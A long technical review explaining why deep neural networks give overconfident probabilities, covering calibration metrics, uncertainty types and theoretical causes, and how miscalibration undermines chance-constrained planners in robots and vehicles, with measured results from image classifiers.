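# Overconfident Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks and Its Effect on Planning

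## Calibration, world models and planners

Many robots, vehicles and software agents choose actions by predicting their outcomes. When a deep neural network makes these predictions, it usually assigns them probabilities, but it can be overconfident, meaning that its predictions are more certain than they should be. For example, it may give 99% probability to outcomes that happen 90% of the time, or predict a narrow range when the real one is wide. Overconfidence affects safety through the planner, the procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. If the network wrongly assigns a collision a probability near zero, the planner gives that collision almost no weight when comparing actions.

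*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a figure of a car whose model predicts too narrow a range of futures. The true range is wider and includes a collision outside the predicted range, so a planner using the model would not foresee it. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and it combines two claims that need separate evidence: that networks predict ranges this narrow, and that planners make worse choices as a result.

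### How a network produces a probability

A classifier sorts an input into one of several classes. Its last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

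Softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities. With two classes, the S-shaped sigmoid function does the same with a single logit. Suppose a network watching the car ahead produces logits of 4 for "keeps going", 1 for "brakes" and 0 for "swerves". Softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Doubling every logit leaves the ranking and the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but the probabilities become 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%, so the predicted probability of a swerve falls by a factor of about fifty. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and add up to one, but not that they match how often cars swerve.

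For a continuous quantity, such as the position of that car in two seconds' time, the network needs to output a whole distribution. A common design, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used for simulated robots, has the network output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which together define a bell curve. In one dimension the training loss for an observed outcome $s$ is

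$$\frac{(\mu - s)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

The first term grows when a large error coincides with a small predicted variance, and the second grows with the variance. If the squared error averages $e$, the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2 = e$, so training pushes the predicted variance towards the average squared error on inputs like the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs.

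Some predictive models don't give a spread of possible outcomes. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model from Meta that controls real robot arms. Its predictor learns to output a single future state for each action, as close as possible to the one that followed, and the output doesn't indicate how certain that prediction is.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they agree with frequencies. Of 100 predictions that a network makes with 80% confidence, about 80 should turn out correct. For discrete outcomes the condition is

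$$P(Y = y \mid \text{the model gives } y \text{ probability } p) = p$$

for every outcome $y$ and every $p$. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply, and underconfident if it is right more often.

For continuous outcomes, calibration is defined with quantiles because there is no single probability to check. Let $F^{-1}(p)$ be the value below which the model places a share $p$ of its probability. A calibrated model satisfies $P(Y \le F^{-1}(p)) = p$ for every $p$, so a 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives an example of miscalibration in which only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile. This distribution is too narrow at the top, which is the same error as in the purple band.

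When a model predicts several classes, most studies test only the probability it gives to the most likely one. Suppose a model gives 90% to "keeps going" and is right 90% of the time, but gives 9.9% to "brakes" and 0.1% to "swerves" when each happens 5% of the time. It passes this test perfectly, even though its probability for swerving is fifty times too low. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that the other probabilities matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action can depend on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. Good calibration on the most likely class is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities a cautious planner needs most are accurate.

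The standard picture of calibration is the reliability curve, which groups predictions by confidence and plots the share correct in each group against the group's average confidence. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. For continuous outcomes, the curve plots the share of outcomes that fell below the model's predicted quantile at each of several levels (10%, 20% and so on). If the predicted spread is too narrow at both ends, too many outcomes fall outside it on each side, so the curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones.

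Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number. It is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged with weights for group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions in three groups.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
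|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 435 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The ECE is 0.078, so confidence and accuracy differ by 7.8 percentage points on average. Every gap in this table reflects overconfidence, but the ECE would be the same if the model were underconfident by the same amounts, because the formula takes absolute values. Errors can also cancel within a group, for example when the model is overconfident on wet roads and underconfident on dry ones.

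A more serious weakness for planning is that the ECE weights each group's gap by the number of predictions in the group. Suppose we add a group of ten predictions in which the network is 95% sure that the road is clear, but the road is clear only half the time. This group adds less than half a percentage point to the ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (0.10 in the table). The ten bad predictions would raise it to 0.45, though a gap estimated from ten cases is unreliable.

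### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose that on some road the car ahead stops hard in 5% of all ten-second stretches. A forecaster who answers "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help a driver predict when the car will stop. A useful forecast also needs sharpness, the concentration of a predictive distribution on a few outcomes, and the facts must support that concentration.

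A proper scoring rule takes both qualities into account. It is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty works out as

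$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot control the second part, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. The other common rule is the log loss, $-\log p$ for the outcome that occurred, which most classifiers minimise in training. Accuracy is too coarse for scoring probabilities. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that, in a two-way choice, accuracy takes into account only which side of one half a probability falls on, so 51% and 99.9% get the same score.

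Suppose brake lights show in a tenth of the stretches of road. A hard stop follows in 41% of those stretches and in 1% of the rest. A forecaster who always answers with the base rate of 5% has an average Brier score of 0.0475. One who watches the lights and answers 41% or 1% is also calibrated, and scores 0.0331. An all-or-nothing forecaster who watches the lights but answers 100% or 0% scores 0.0680, which is worse than ignoring the lights. This forecaster's log loss is infinite, because hard stops sometimes follow a forecast of 0%.

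Lane explains this by splitting a strictly proper score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the risky stretches from the safe ones. The two forecasters who watch the lights get the same credit for resolution (0.0144), but only the all-or-nothing one is penalized for miscalibration (0.0349). Malik and colleagues call the resolution term "sharpness", as is common, but it is better to keep the two terms separate, because the all-or-nothing forecasts in this example are much sharper without carrying any more information.

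### Two kinds of uncertainty

A driver approaching an amber light may brake or go through. Footage of a million such drivers would give a better estimate of the odds, but it would not show what this driver will do. Randomness that remains however much data the model has is outcome noise, or "aleatoric" uncertainty in the technical literature. Model uncertainty, or "epistemic" uncertainty, is the kind that more data removes, in the usual definition. It arises when a model trained in dry weather is first used on an icy road. The stopping distance on ice may be quite predictable, but the training data had no examples of it.

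A network that outputs a mean and a variance can represent outcome noise, but model uncertainty needs a different method. Chua and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random resample of the same data, and used the disagreement among their predictions to estimate model uncertainty. The predictions should agree where data is plentiful and tend to diverge far from that data.

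The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely clean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for more concepts than two terms can distinguish. More data also reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that some model uncertainty does not change however many more examples come from the same source, but disappears after a single observation from a different one. For example, another million miles of driving on dry roads won't reduce a model's uncertainty about grip on ice if that grip is unrelated to anything measured on dry roads.

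### Planning with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that takes an internal summary of the situation and a candidate action, and returns a predictive distribution over what comes next, including rewards and safety costs. Some systems use the model only to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy may then run without the model, but it can keep the model's errors. Other systems consult the model before every action, usually through model predictive control.

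In each cycle, the planner generates many action sequences, each a few steps long. To score a sequence, it starts from the current state, draws a next state from the world model's predicted distribution, feeds that state back into the model with the next action, and continues to the end of the sequence. It repeats this with fresh draws and averages the rewards. Then it carries out the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, observes the result and starts again.

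Malik and colleagues used this method to order perishable stock for a shop. Their planner tried 5,000 random sequences of orders over five days, scored each with 300 draws from the model, and placed only the first day's order. *V-JEPA 2* uses the same loop to control robot arms, but its planner starts with random sequences and then concentrates its sampling around the best ones.

A possible future can affect a score only if at least one draw reaches it. With 300 draws, an outcome that the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance will fail to appear about three times in four. Constant replanning protects against overconfidence because each new observation can correct a bad forecast, but only if there is time to react. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. By the time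 the obstacle reappears, the robot may be too close to stop.

### Chance constraints

Averaging rewards may not be protection enough against rare disasters, so many planners add a rule about risk. The strictest would allow only plans that are safe under every possible behaviour of other road users. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, consider this too cautious for ordinary traffic. The common alternative is a chance constraint, which allows a plan only if its predicted probability of failure is below a set limit:

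$$P(\text{collision}) \le \delta$$

The constraint applies at the scoring step of the cycle. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) estimates a collision probability for every candidate sequence and rejects any sequence above the limit, however well it scores otherwise.

If an obstacle's predicted position follows a bell curve, the limit can be converted into a distance. For a 1% limit, the formula in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) requires the planned path to clear the obstacle's expected position by about 2.33 times the predicted standard deviation, plus the space the two bodies take up. A standard deviation of 1 metre thus adds about 2.33 metres of clearance.

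Even with perfect probabilities, the rule permits some collisions by design. It also usually applies to each time step separately, and *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee the same level of safety for the whole trip. If each of twenty steps has an independent 1% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 18%.

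Serfling and colleagues stress that the limit no longer bounds the real risk when the probabilities are wrong. A predicted spread that is too wide can rule out every route through a crowd and leave the robot standing still. If the predicted spread is half its true size, the required clearance shrinks from 2.33 metres to 1.16, but the planner still calculates that the plan meets the 1% limit.

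## Mathematical reasons why trained networks become overconfident

The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimised it over every situation in which it will be used would give true probabilities, provided it could represent them. Training instead minimises the loss over a finite set of past examples, and the two goals diverge once the network starts to fit chance patterns in that set. Most mathematical explanations of overconfidence start from this difference. The others concern the kinds of function a network can produce, and more data of the same kind does not remove these causes.

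### Weights that keep growing

A classifier can choose between two labels using a single logit, which is a weighted sum of the input's features. If a weight vector of length 1 gives a training example a logit of 1 in favour of the right label, that example has a margin of 1. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction leaves every decision unchanged, but raises the confidence and lowers the log loss for this example.

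| Length of weights | Logit | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The loss on a correctly classified training example never quite reaches zero, so scaling up the weights always reduces it further. Scaling up the weights also raises the loss on any example the classifier gets wrong. If the training data are linearly separable, some choice of weights puts every example on the correct side of the decision boundary, and scaling up those weights reduces the loss on all of them.

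Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights then grow under gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The examples nearest the boundary have a logit of 1 under $\hat{w}$, so their logits grow like $\log t$ during training. The classifier's estimated probability of misclassifying them therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Training ten times as long makes this probability about ten times smaller, although the classifier has seen no new data.

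Near-certainty would be correct if the classes also never overlapped outside the training set, but it is overconfident when chance affects the labels, as with the drivers who may or may not stop at an amber light. A linear classifier with at least as many features as examples can usually separate even labels that contain a lot of chance. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied this case with Gaussian features and labels drawn from a known logistic model. They proved that as the data grow, gradient descent approaches the true probabilities if it stops at the ideal moment, but keeps a calibration error that does not vanish if it runs to convergence. Nobody can find the ideal moment this way in practice, because it depends on the unknown true weights. But both versions have the same number of parameters,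 so the miscalibration in this setting comes from prolonged training and not from the parameter count alone.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training set, the length of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the log loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If the remaining mistakes account for nearly all of that final loss, the network typically gave the right class a probability of around two in a million when it was wrong. Soudry and colleagues advise ignoring the rising loss and using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable for a user who needs only the label, but for a planner that uses the probabilities, the network from the 50th pass is better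 by log loss.

The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, for example when the earlier layers have stopped changing and the last layer can separate the training set. Other training methods may converge to a different weight direction, but any method that drives a linear classifier's log loss to zero must increase the norm of its weights.

Penalising large logits stops them from growing without limit, because each example then has a finite best logit. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses such penalties for linear classifiers, including label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly below 100%. In the paper's two-class formula, smoothing with a strength of 0.1 puts the best logit at 2.3, which is 91% confidence. The developer's choice of strength determines this figure, regardless of how often the label is right.

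### Overconfidence when data are plentiful

A classifier can be overconfident even if it does not fit its training data perfectly. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analysed logistic regression, the one-logit classifier described above, under favourable conditions. The features are Gaussian, the labels come from a logistic model, and the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of features $d$. In the limit where both numbers grow while $d/n$ stays at a small fixed value, the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. With ten times as much data, it is still overconfident, but by about a tenth as much.

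The reason is visible in an exact formula for how often label 1 occurs when the classifier gives it probability $p$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\| \sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

Here $w_\star$ is the true weight vector, $\hat w$ is the fitted one, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $Z$ is a standard normal random variable. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the classifier's logit.

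The fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction because they partly fit chance patterns in the training data. When the classifier produces a high logit, some of it comes from patterns unrelated to the label. The true logit is therefore lower on average (the first term) and varies from one input to another (the second term). This variation lowers accuracy further because the sigmoid flattens towards 100%, so an input whose true logit is above the average gains less probability than one equally far below it loses.

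Suppose the true and fitted weight vectors both have length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.9 gives an average true logit of 1.98, which corresponds to a probability of 87.8%. Averaging over the variation in the true logit, which has a standard deviation of 0.87, lowers the probability to 85%. If training had also stretched the fitted weights to length 3, predictions made with 90% confidence would be right only about 76% of the time.

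The same formula applies to unlikely events, which matter more to a planner. With both lengths at 2 again, an event that the classifier gives a 1% chance happens 2.2% of the time, and one that it gives a 0.1% chance happens 0.29% of the time. For rarer events, the error is smaller in percentage points, but the classifier underestimates the risk by a larger factor.

In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found calibration curves almost identical to the theoretical ones. They also ran logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 features each. The classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and more overconfident on artificial labels that they drew from a fitted logistic model, for which logistic regression is the correct model by construction.

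However, not every classifier of this type is overconfident. Overconfidence follows whenever the curve that turns logits into probabilities bends downwards everywhere above 50%, as the sigmoid does. A curve designed to bend upwards just above 50% produced an underconfident classifier, but the effect was weak and appeared only for probabilities between 50% and 51%. Underconfidence cannot extend over the whole range, because any curve that levels off at 100% must bend downwards somewhere.

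The result also assumes training without a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Such a penalty generally reduces the calibration error, as long as it shortens the fitted weights without turning them much further from the true direction. In the example above, shortening the fitted vector from 2 to about 1.6 would make the classifier right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and shortening it further would make it underconfident. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty for calibration may differ from the best one for accuracy. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li, 2025) proved that, in this Gaussian setting, knowing the angle between the fitted and true weights is enough to calibrate the probabilities. Li's correction mixes the classifier's output with a random guess, using an estimate of the angle to set the proportion.

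Textbook statistics assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of data points $n$ grows without limit. Under that assumption, the calibration error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is about equally likely to be towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Consistent overconfidence appears only when the number of features grows with the data. Bai and colleagues consider this second assumption more realistic, and it probably is for modern models, which developers tend to enlarge as they collect more data.

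### Inputs far from the training data

The two previous arguments concern new inputs of the same kind as the training data. On inputs of a different kind, many networks become certain for a geometric reason. Their layers use ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

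*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that confidence tends to 100% along almost every straight line leading outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in a single one. From that point each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share the highest rate, the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

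With two classes whose logit gap widens by 0.2 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 5, 99.3% at 25 and 99.995% at 50. These figures match the table above because moving the input outwards increases the logit gap just as larger weights do. Dividing all logits by a constant is a common fix, but it only moves the high confidence further out. The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear function within a region, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network.

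The theorem gives no distance at which this happens, and it does not strictly apply to images because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested four image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, about 8 and 10 for two networks trained on photographs, and 28 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved those values back into the range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. The distance can therefore be quite short, although driving footage is much less strange than scaled noise.

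A world model that takes positions and speeds as inputs, instead of pixels, has no such natural limit on their values. The planner also feeds the model's predicted states back into it, so small errors can add up until the inputs are unlike any in the training data. The theorem does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to rely on low confidence as a warning sign.

Hein and colleagues proved that a network built from bell-shaped functions around its training examples approaches equal probability for every class far from all of them. Layer normalisation, a more common design choice, rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence on squared error, bounded however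 distant the input.

A network with bounded outputs can still be highly confident, since a logit capped at 10 allows a predicted probability of 99.995%. The bound also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues showed that, in a network with layer normalisation, other weights can fit the training data equally well but allow unbounded outputs.

### Predicted variances that follow the training error

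When a model predicts a mean and a variance for a continuous quantity, overfitting makes the variance too small, because training pushes it towards the average squared error on the training data, which is lower than the error on new data.

Linear regression shows how overconfident a fitted model can become. Suppose the outcome noise has a variance of 1 and the model fits $d$ weights to $n$ examples. The weights partly fit the noise, which lowers the average squared error on the training data to $1 - d/n$ but raises it to about $1/(1 - d/n)$ on new data with Gaussian features. A standard deviation estimated from the training error is therefore about $1 - d/n$ times the correct value. With 10,000 examples and 100 weights, it is 1% too small. With 1,000 examples and 500 weights, it is half the correct value, which is the error that cut the clearance around an obstacle from 2.33 metres to 1.16.

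A network flexible enough to memorise its training data can become much more overconfident. The log loss of a classifier cannot fall below zero, but the loss for a predicted variance has no lower limit, because $\log \sigma^2$ tends to minus infinity as the variance tends to zero. Suppose positions vary by 1 metre around their best prediction, and the network has memorised the recorded positions to within 0.1 metres. Lowering its predicted standard deviation from 1 metre to 0.1 reduces the training loss from about 0 to −3.6. If its errors on new data are still about 1 metre, the loss on that data rises from 1 to 95. The network's 99% interval then extends only 0.26 metres either side of the prediction and contains about a fifth of new outcomes.

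Setting a minimum variance or stopping training early keeps the variance from collapsing completely. The variance still follows the training error, though, so developers need held-out data to measure how much too small it is.

Even with exactly the right variance, a bell curve cannot represent two distinct outcomes, because it has a single peak. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb stays there 95% of the time and steps 2 metres into the road 5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres around either position. The best-fitting bell curve is centred 0.1 metres into the road and has a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. It puts the probability that the pedestrian is more than 1.5 metres into the road at 0.09%, when the true figure is 5%. It also puts about a third of its probability between 0.3 and 1.5 metres, where the pedestrian almost never is.

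The curve is thus too wide around the common outcome and assigns far too little probability to the dangerous one. More data would not help, because the curve already has the correct mean and variance. An ensemble would not help either if all its members had learned the same curve. A network that outputs several weighted peaks can represent the step into the road, but only if its training data contain enough such steps.

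### Rare classes

Dangerous outcomes are usually scarce in training data, and overfitting affects scarce classes most. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why overfitting has this uneven effect in linear classifiers. In its model, each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud of points, one class is rarer than the other, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. When there are few enough examples per feature, the classes are linearly separable, and the paper studies the classifier with the widest margin. Gradient descent approaches the direction of this classifier in the setting of Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

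On new data, the logits of each class follow a normal distribution, and the distributions of the two classes overlap. On the training data they don't overlap, because every example that would have fallen short of the margin sits exactly on it. Each class then follows a rectified Gaussian distribution, in which the part of the curve below the margin is cut off and its examples are piled up at the margin. Some of these examples would be on the wrong side of the decision boundary if the classifier had not been trained on them.

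The rare class has a larger share of its examples in the pile. Overfitting can move the logits of the training examples only by a limited total amount, and moving the logits of a rare class uses little of that amount because the class has few examples. The classifier can therefore place its boundary close to the rare class and still classify every training example correctly.

In one example, a rare class makes up 5% of the data, there are about 13 training examples per feature, and each class centre is 1.62 noise standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres. Solving the paper's equations for this case puts 46% of the rare training examples on the margin, compared with about 5% of the common ones. The classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, but on new data it misclassifies 2.3% of common cases and 34.5% of rare ones.

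Lyu and colleagues found the same cut-off shape when they trained linear classifiers on real features from gene-expression data, photographs and film reviews. They also studied what happens when the rare class becomes rarer as the problem grows. If the classes are only moderately distinct, an unadjusted classifier then misses nearly every rare case. Giving the rare class a wider margin, which they call margin rebalancing, can avoid this.

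Their section on calibration holds the length of the weights at 1, so it leaves out the growth described earlier. In the 5% example, suppose weights of length 1 give a new case a logit of −0.5, just on the "common" side of the boundary. They put the probability that it belongs to the rare class at 38%, far above the true value of 9.8%. Stretching the same weights to length 10 lowers the estimate to 0.7%, which is far too low, and 18% of all rare cases would get an estimate that low or lower. If the rare class is "collision", stretching the weights turns a classifier that is too cautious into one that is dangerously confident.

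In the paper's simulations, calibration gets worse as one class becomes rarer, but the classifier has rebalanced margins. Rebalancing moves the boundary towards the common class, so the classifier overstates the probability of the rare one. In the 5% example, a case on the new boundary gets 50% when the true probability is 5%. The simulations therefore do not show that imbalance makes rare events look too unlikely. The paper proves that the Brier score gets worse with imbalance after rebalancing, but reports only the simulated trend for calibration error. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) states that imbalance can make a model overconfident about the common class and less certain about the rare one, which fits the case of stretched weights without rebalancing.

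The part of this work that applies best to collisions is its warning that perfect training accuracy on rare events means little. The probabilities apply less well, because the main theorem assumes that rare examples keep accumulating as the data grow, while a fleet's records may contain only a handful of serious collisions of one type, or none. Many planners also have no collision classifier and calculate the risk from predicted positions instead.

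### Large pretrained networks

These theorems mostly do not cover language models and large video models. Weights grow without limit only if the network has fitted its training set perfectly. A language model typically sees much of its text only once or a few times, and the next word is often uncertain, so its training loss stays well above zero. The argument becomes more relevant when developers later train such a model for many passes on a small labelled set. For the error proportional to $d/n$, it is unclear what $d$ should be in a network with billions of parameters, most of which do not correspond to a feature. Bai and colleagues leave nonlinear models as an open problem.

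The proof about distant inputs requires logits to be exactly linear within each region. It does not cover most language models, because they use layer normalisation and smooth alternatives to ReLU. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues proved for infinitely wide networks is of little use for predicting how confident a real network will be. The work on rare classes does not explain how imbalance changes the features that a network learns, a question that Lyu and colleagues leave to future research.

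The mathematical results apply most closely when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, for example to recognise dangerous situations from a few thousand labelled clips. That layer is a linear classifier, its training data are often separable, and the results on weight growth and rare classes are both directly relevant. For a large network trained as a whole, we cannot tell from these proofs even whether its probabilities will be too high or too low.

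## Measured calibration of networks and language-model agents

Where the proofs are inconclusive, researchers can measure a network's calibration directly on labelled examples it did not see in training. They have done this mostly with image classifiers. Early results suggested widespread overconfidence. In more recent results, some classifiers are underconfident on images like their training data, but large overconfidence on unfamiliar images is still common.

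### Early measurements

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities in binary classification. Guo and colleagues tested whether this still held for the much deeper networks of 2017. They trained image and document classifiers on ten data sets and measured calibration on held-out examples from the same data sets. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4% and 10%.

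One of their comparisons uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

On two of the data sets the ECE was below 1%, but these tasks were easy, with error rates of about 2% and 3%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. A low ECE is therefore less reassuring when the network is rarely wrong. A useful check is to compare the real error rate with the one implied by the network's confidence, which is 100% minus its average confidence. One ResNet variant had an error rate of 27% on CIFAR-100 and an ECE of 12.67%. If the ECE came entirely from overconfidence, the network's confidence implied an error rate of about 14%, roughly half the real one.

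Guo and colleagues also changed the networks one feature at a time. Adding or widening layers in a ResNet raised the ECE substantially, even where it reduced the error rate. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty was raised well beyond the level that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy alone will end up with a more overconfident network than a stronger penalty would give.

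These experiments cover only a few networks, and Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the pattern. But the pattern fits the earlier argument about growing weights, because a larger network can more easily classify all of its training examples correctly.

### Distorted and unfamiliar inputs

A robot or car will meet conditions its training data did not cover, so held-out examples from the same source as that data are an easy test. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured calibration under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

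The networks' calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger. Ideally, their confidence would have fallen as fast as their accuracy. Across the 80 distortions, the standard network had a median ECE of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.2% on ImageNet. For a quarter of the distortions, ECE was at least 28.8% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on ImageNet. Networks with twice as many filters per layer did no better under medium and strong distortion.

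The study compared seven ways of producing probabilities and found that good calibration on ordinary test images usually did not carry over to distorted ones. A developer who has checked calibration only on data like the training set therefore knows little about how well calibrated the network will be in fog or with a dirty lens.

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then tested them on a different set of characters. Most of the methods gave high-confidence predictions for these characters. In another test, classifiers trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA were given a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Such a classifier can indicate uncertainty about a new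 bacterium, or a new type of vehicle, only by spreading its probability among the classes it was trained on, all of which are wrong.

### Newer architectures

Image classifiers were once mostly convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. By 2021, developers had begun to use Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They had also begun to pretrain networks on very large image collections before adapting them to a task.

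*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families, including Vision Transformers and several convolutional designs. The most accurate recent families were also among the best calibrated on ImageNet, without any correction. As image distortion increased, calibration got worse, but more slowly in the two non-convolutional families than in the others.

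These results complicate the earlier finding about network size. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, but they were better calibrated under distribution shift. Size also did not explain the differences between families, since at any given accuracy the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a convolutional family.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After a simple correction for average overconfidence, one of the models had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% at the three dataset sizes. Pretraining for longer made the models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. The researchers suggest that architecture is the main cause of the remaining differences, but they infer this mostly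 by ruling out other causes. The model families also differ in their training procedures, which the study did not vary separately.

### Underconfident image models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established image models with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the most accurate models were no longer the best calibrated. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%. A Vision Transformer was right only 81.8% of the time but had an ECE of 3.8%.

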